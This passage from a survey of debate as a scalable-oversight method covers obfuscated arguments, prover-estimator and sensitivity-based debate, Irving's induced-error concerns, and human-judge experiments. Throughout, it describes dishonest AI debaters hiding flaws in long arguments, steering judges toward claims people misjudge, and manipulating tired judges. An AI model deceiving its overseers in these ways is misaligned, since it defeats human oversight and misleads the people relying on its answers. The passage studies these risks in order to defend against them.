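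An expert can't always expose a wrong conclusion by explaining how they know it is wrong. Experts often rely on concepts and instincts built up over many similar problems, and an argument that a layperson can follow may have a completely different structure. The expert may then be sure of the answer but unable to find the mistake in that argument, or to convince the judge that there must be one.

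The evidence for this is all examples. Barnes and Christiano didn't report how often obfuscated arguments won, or whether other physicists could find the flaws. But the logical version shows that the problem doesn't depend on physics or on poor judges. The problem also affects factored cognition, because a helper who splits a question can include subquestions that nobody knows how to answer.

They conclude that debate can establish a long argument only if a random search would find a flaw when there is one. This is possible if the argument is short enough, or if the conclusion could be false only when the argument has many flaws. Two later proposals start from the second possibility.

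### Putting a probability on each piece

Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced prover-estimator debate in 2025. In this method, the honest side doesn't need to find the flaw. The prover answers a question and splits the argument for that answer into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover then picks one claim, predicts whether its probability is too high or too low, and splits that claim in turn. This continues until a person judges the last claim.

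The prover earns points by correctly predicting whether the estimator's probability for a claim is too high or too low. In the final round, the human verdict shows the error. In earlier rounds, the error is the gap between the estimator's probability for the claim and the probability implied by the new estimates for its pieces. Correctly predicting a larger error earns more points, and each round is worth more than the one before.

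Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator can reject the conclusion and still give each claim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the 90% estimate is only ten points too low. If the prover hides a flaw the same way one level down, the estimate there is off by about one point. So the prover gains very little from an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

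The drawback is that the estimator can also defeat some honest arguments. If ten true claims are all needed for a conclusion, a dishonest estimator can doubt each by only 10% and still reject the whole. The honest prover can show only that each estimate is slightly wrong. To rule this out, an honest prover has to find a stable way to split the argument. If $\varepsilon$ is the largest chance that the verdict on any one piece is reversed, a split is $\rho$-stable when

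$$P(\text{the conclusion is reversed}) \leq \rho \, \varepsilon$$

for every value of $\varepsilon$ and every way in which the reversals might occur together. If a conclusion needs all ten claims, $\rho$ is 10, because ten separate 10% doubts can add up to certainty that something is wrong. The weakest-link rule therefore makes long arguments unstable, for the same reason that doubts accumulate in the preface paradox. Conclusions that rest on a clear majority of the evidence are more stable.

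Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover who has a stable split and knows the answer to every piece is guaranteed a minimum expected score against any estimator. They also prove that an honest estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average score low, even when the split is unstable, without using vastly more computing power than the prover. The method therefore errs towards rejecting arguments, including some true ones.

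The guarantee against a dishonest prover holds only on average over many questions, so it doesn't ensure the right result on each one. The bound on the estimator's computing power also contains the factor $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of pieces in a split. That factor is 64 for two pieces and over a billion for ten, so the proof is useful only for splits into a few pieces.

Stability was difficult to define correctly. Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest keeping mathematical claims out of this kind of debate, because a proof can fail at a single step. Debaters could prove those claims in Lean and leave only the less exact ones for the estimator.

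### Objecting that a split is too sensitive

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published a simpler method in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026). The opponent can object that a conclusion depends too heavily on small errors in its pieces. If the objection is correct, the splitter loses immediately. Otherwise the opponent picks one piece at random, and the debate continues with that piece.

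In their example, an AI system has written a social science paper and defends one of its statistical assumptions. Both sides agree that the assumption is justified if a majority of the correct, published papers on the subject support it. Suppose there are 99 such papers, so at least 50 must support it. The splitter lists the papers that supposedly support the assumption, and the opponent picks one to check.

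If the splitter lists 66 papers and the assumption is unjustified, at most 49 papers support it. At least 17 of the 66 entries are then false, so a single random check has at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26%) of finding a false one. If the splitter lists only 50 papers, one false entry is enough to turn a minority into a majority, and the opponent may have to check all 50 to find it.

| Papers that supposedly support the assumption | False entries if the assumption is unjustified | Chance that one check finds a false entry | Chance that ten checks find one |
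|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 | At least 17 | At least 26% | At least 96% |
| 55 of 99 | At least 6 | At least 11% | At least 72% |
| 50 of 99 | At least 1 | At least 2% | At least 20% |

Li and colleagues measure this with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. Give each piece a weight $t_i$ of zero or more, so that any set of pieces $B$ whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that makes this possible:

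$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \geq 1 \ \text{ for every such set } B$$

With 66 papers on the list, any 17 can change the conclusion, so each gets a weight of 1/17 and the total weight $\rho$ is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 papers, any single one can change it, so each gets a weight of 1 and the total is 50. The opponent picks each entry with probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is false, the splitter's false entries must form one of the sets $B$, so the opponent picks a false entry with probability at least $1/\rho$. The opponent has to understand how the entries combine, but doesn't have to know which are false.

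The splitter then has to defend the chosen piece by splitting it too, and a person judges only the final leaf. If the sensitivity never exceeds $\rho$ and the debate has $d$ levels, a splitter who gave the wrong answer loses with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, this probability is at least 1 in 64, so about 300 repetitions would expose the lie with 99% probability. A full three-level tree with 99 pieces per split would have about 970,000 leaves.

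This guarantee holds for every question, whereas the one for prover-estimator debate holds on average. Honesty is also the best strategy for each side, whatever the other side does. An honest splitter who knows the answers and can keep every split below the limit always wins.

Li and colleagues also prove that no other method can do much better under the same assumptions. If every split has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$ and no leaf appears twice, any method that is usually right needs on the order of $\rho^d$ verdicts on leaves, even if it can see the entire tree and has an honest opponent's help. With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, a method needs at least 52 verdicts to be right 90% of the time, including any that the opponent looks up without asking the judge.

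Both the guarantee and the lower bound treat human judgement as a fixed oracle that gives one answer to each question, and they count that answer as correct. The debaters can ask for the answer but can't examine how the person reached it. Li and colleagues note that computer scientists have much more powerful ways to check a computation when they can look inside it. They think it implausible that these methods would work for human judgement, because someone would need the equivalent of a person's source code.

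Judges' mistakes can easily hide a signal as weak as one in 64. Suppose that judges wrongly reject 4% of true leaves and accept 20% of false ones, as in the earlier example, and that their mistakes are random. An honest splitter would lose 4% of debates, and a dishonest one might lose only 5.2%. It would take a couple of thousand debates to tell them apart reliably.

Bowkis and colleagues' concern about shared assumptions applies here too. If all 66 papers relied on the same faulty survey, and a judge reading one of them couldn't tell, every random check would pass and the false conclusion would stand.

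### Questions that debaters choose

Mistakes are most dangerous when a debater can predict them. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) distinguishes the questions people normally receive, which he calls the natural distribution, from those that reach them at the end of a debate between trained debaters, which he calls the induced distribution. People who do well on natural questions may do badly on induced ones.

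For example, suppose people answer 99% of ordinary questions correctly. A debater trained to win may learn to steer every debate towards the 1% that people get wrong. People could then misjudge every small claim they see in the debates, even though they would still score 99% on a test of ordinary questions.

So the high agreement in earlier studies doesn't show that people could judge the leaves of an argument designed to deceive them. Nobody had trained InstructGPT, for example, to find claims that would fool Min and colleagues' fact-checkers. An AI system rewarded for getting false claims accepted might choose the kinds of claim those fact-checkers got wrong, such as claims that use vague job titles or only appear to be supported.

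Irving proposes assuming that people are wrong on at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, and that nobody knows which. The splitter's argument then has to survive any set of errors of that size. To enforce this, the opponent can overturn some of the human answers and replace them at will. If $\mu$ is the distribution of questions and $R(x) = 1$ means that the opponent overturns the answer to question $x$, the limit is

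$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}\bigl[R(x) = 1\bigr] \leq \varepsilon$$

When both debaters have unlimited computing power, the splitter can win only with an argument that is robust to this many errors. An argument that depends on one unusual leaf would fail, because the opponent could overturn that answer. Irving is less sure what happens with realistic limits on computing power.

The opponent also has to overturn answers consistently, or it could reject any answer that was inconvenient. Irving suggests saving a copy of the opponent at the start of the debate and letting that copy decide, question by question, which answers to overturn. Sampling questions from $\mu$ would show whether the copy overturns answers too often. But the copy would have to anticipate a lot about the coming debate, and Irving doesn't yet know how to avoid this.

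The answer depends on which questions $\mu$ covers. If it covers ordinary questions, the debaters may still concentrate on the small fraction that people get wrong. If it covers the questions that debaters produce, researchers can collect them by running the debaters, but would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

In a comment on Irving's proposal, Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose $\varepsilon$ by experiment, since many of the questions have no answer key. He also doubted that many arguments would survive. He imagined a debate about whether a particular computer program eventually stops, with the human judge replaced by an oracle that answers such questions correctly for every program. The opponent could overturn every answer relevant to that program, because those are a tiny fraction of the answers about all possible programs. A splitter who couldn't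 prove the result independently would then lose.

Irving replied that people can sometimes get more accurate answers by using more resources, such as giving a team of experts more time. Comparing these answers with ordinary verdicts would give some idea of $\varepsilon$, if researchers also knew $\mu$. Alternatively, he suggested raising $\varepsilon$ until debate stopped making progress on useful work, then lowering it a little. He conceded that this bases the tolerance on competitiveness rather than safety.

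His reply helps with choosing a number but doesn't answer the objection about the oracle. Wei Dai assumed that the opponent sees the question under debate before deciding which answers to overturn. That matches Irving's procedure, in which the question comes before the saved copy. An argument with many separate lines of support might still survive, but only if the opponent couldn't overturn every line within the limit.

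A single error rate may also oversimplify how people make mistakes. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, pointed out that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or being manipulated, and that manipulation pushes their mistakes in a particular direction. A dishonest debater could therefore try to cause errors as well as look for existing ones.

### Experiments with human judges

Two recent experiments tested whether people can resist a wrong answer from an AI system. In the first, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban. The participants guessed, talked to an older OpenAI model, and answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. When asked directly, it had answered three of each person's four questions correctly.

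Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation, which is roughly a debate with one turn per side.

| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People before talking to the model | 55% |
| People after talking to the model | 69% |
| People who also read arguments for both answers | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

People did no better than if they had always accepted the model's answer. Reading both arguments gave no significant benefit overall, and it made people's probabilities less accurate. It did help when the model was wrong, and those cases matter most for catching deception. But that result came from an unplanned analysis of only a quarter of the questions.

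Some people caught the model's mistakes by cross-examining it. The researchers read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 40, the person drew out a contradiction, combined useful information from several questions, or both. In another 20, the model gave the right answer this time. Promising a bonus for good questioning made no clear difference.

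In another experiment by the same team, participants read long answers from GPT-4 and then researched them online. Afterwards they were more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong. Some participants also received AI-written guidance on what to look up, but it did not help overall. In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues warn that these results apply only to the simple methods they tested and provide little evidence about better ones.

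Full debates did better in a study of beliefs about scientific and technological discoveries, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten subjects that few people know well, including supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft never existed. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

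| What people did | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Questioned one AI system defending one statement | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, then took a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, then voted with more weight for confident people | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant, as were both gains from voting, but the gain on related questions wasn't. People who had read the debate gained nothing more from discussing it in a group.

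The improvement is encouraging but smaller than it looks. People who read a debate started below 50% accuracy. Guessing at random the second time would have raised their accuracy to about 50%, and that rise alone would have been more than half of their gain. The group that questioned a single AI system started at about 51%, so guessing would not have improved its accuracy. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not ask specialists to verify them.

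Neither study tested how people judge small claims on their own. Recchia and colleagues' participants answered whole questions, and Carro and colleagues' participants read whole debates, which never narrowed to one small claim. Barnes and Christiano ran physics debates that ended with a single sub-question, but they published no accuracy figures for it. Carro and colleagues also assigned each debater a statement to defend and didn't train the debaters to exploit the judges. They acknowledge that their results describe average cases, not the worst claims a hostile debater might find.

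Experiments with AI judges suggest that for debate to help, the judge has to check the criticism instead of just summarising it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI model solved programming and logic problems, another criticised the solutions, and a weaker one judged them. Criticism improved the verdicts in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the judge checked the criticism, and the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit.

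To test leaf judgements directly, researchers would first train debaters to win, including when defending false claims. People would then judge the leaves those debaters chose, mixed with leaves from ordinary arguments, and experts with much more time would supply the correct answers. If people did much worse on the debaters' leaves, Irving's concern would be justified, and people's accuracy on ordinary claims would be a poor guide to whether debate is safe.
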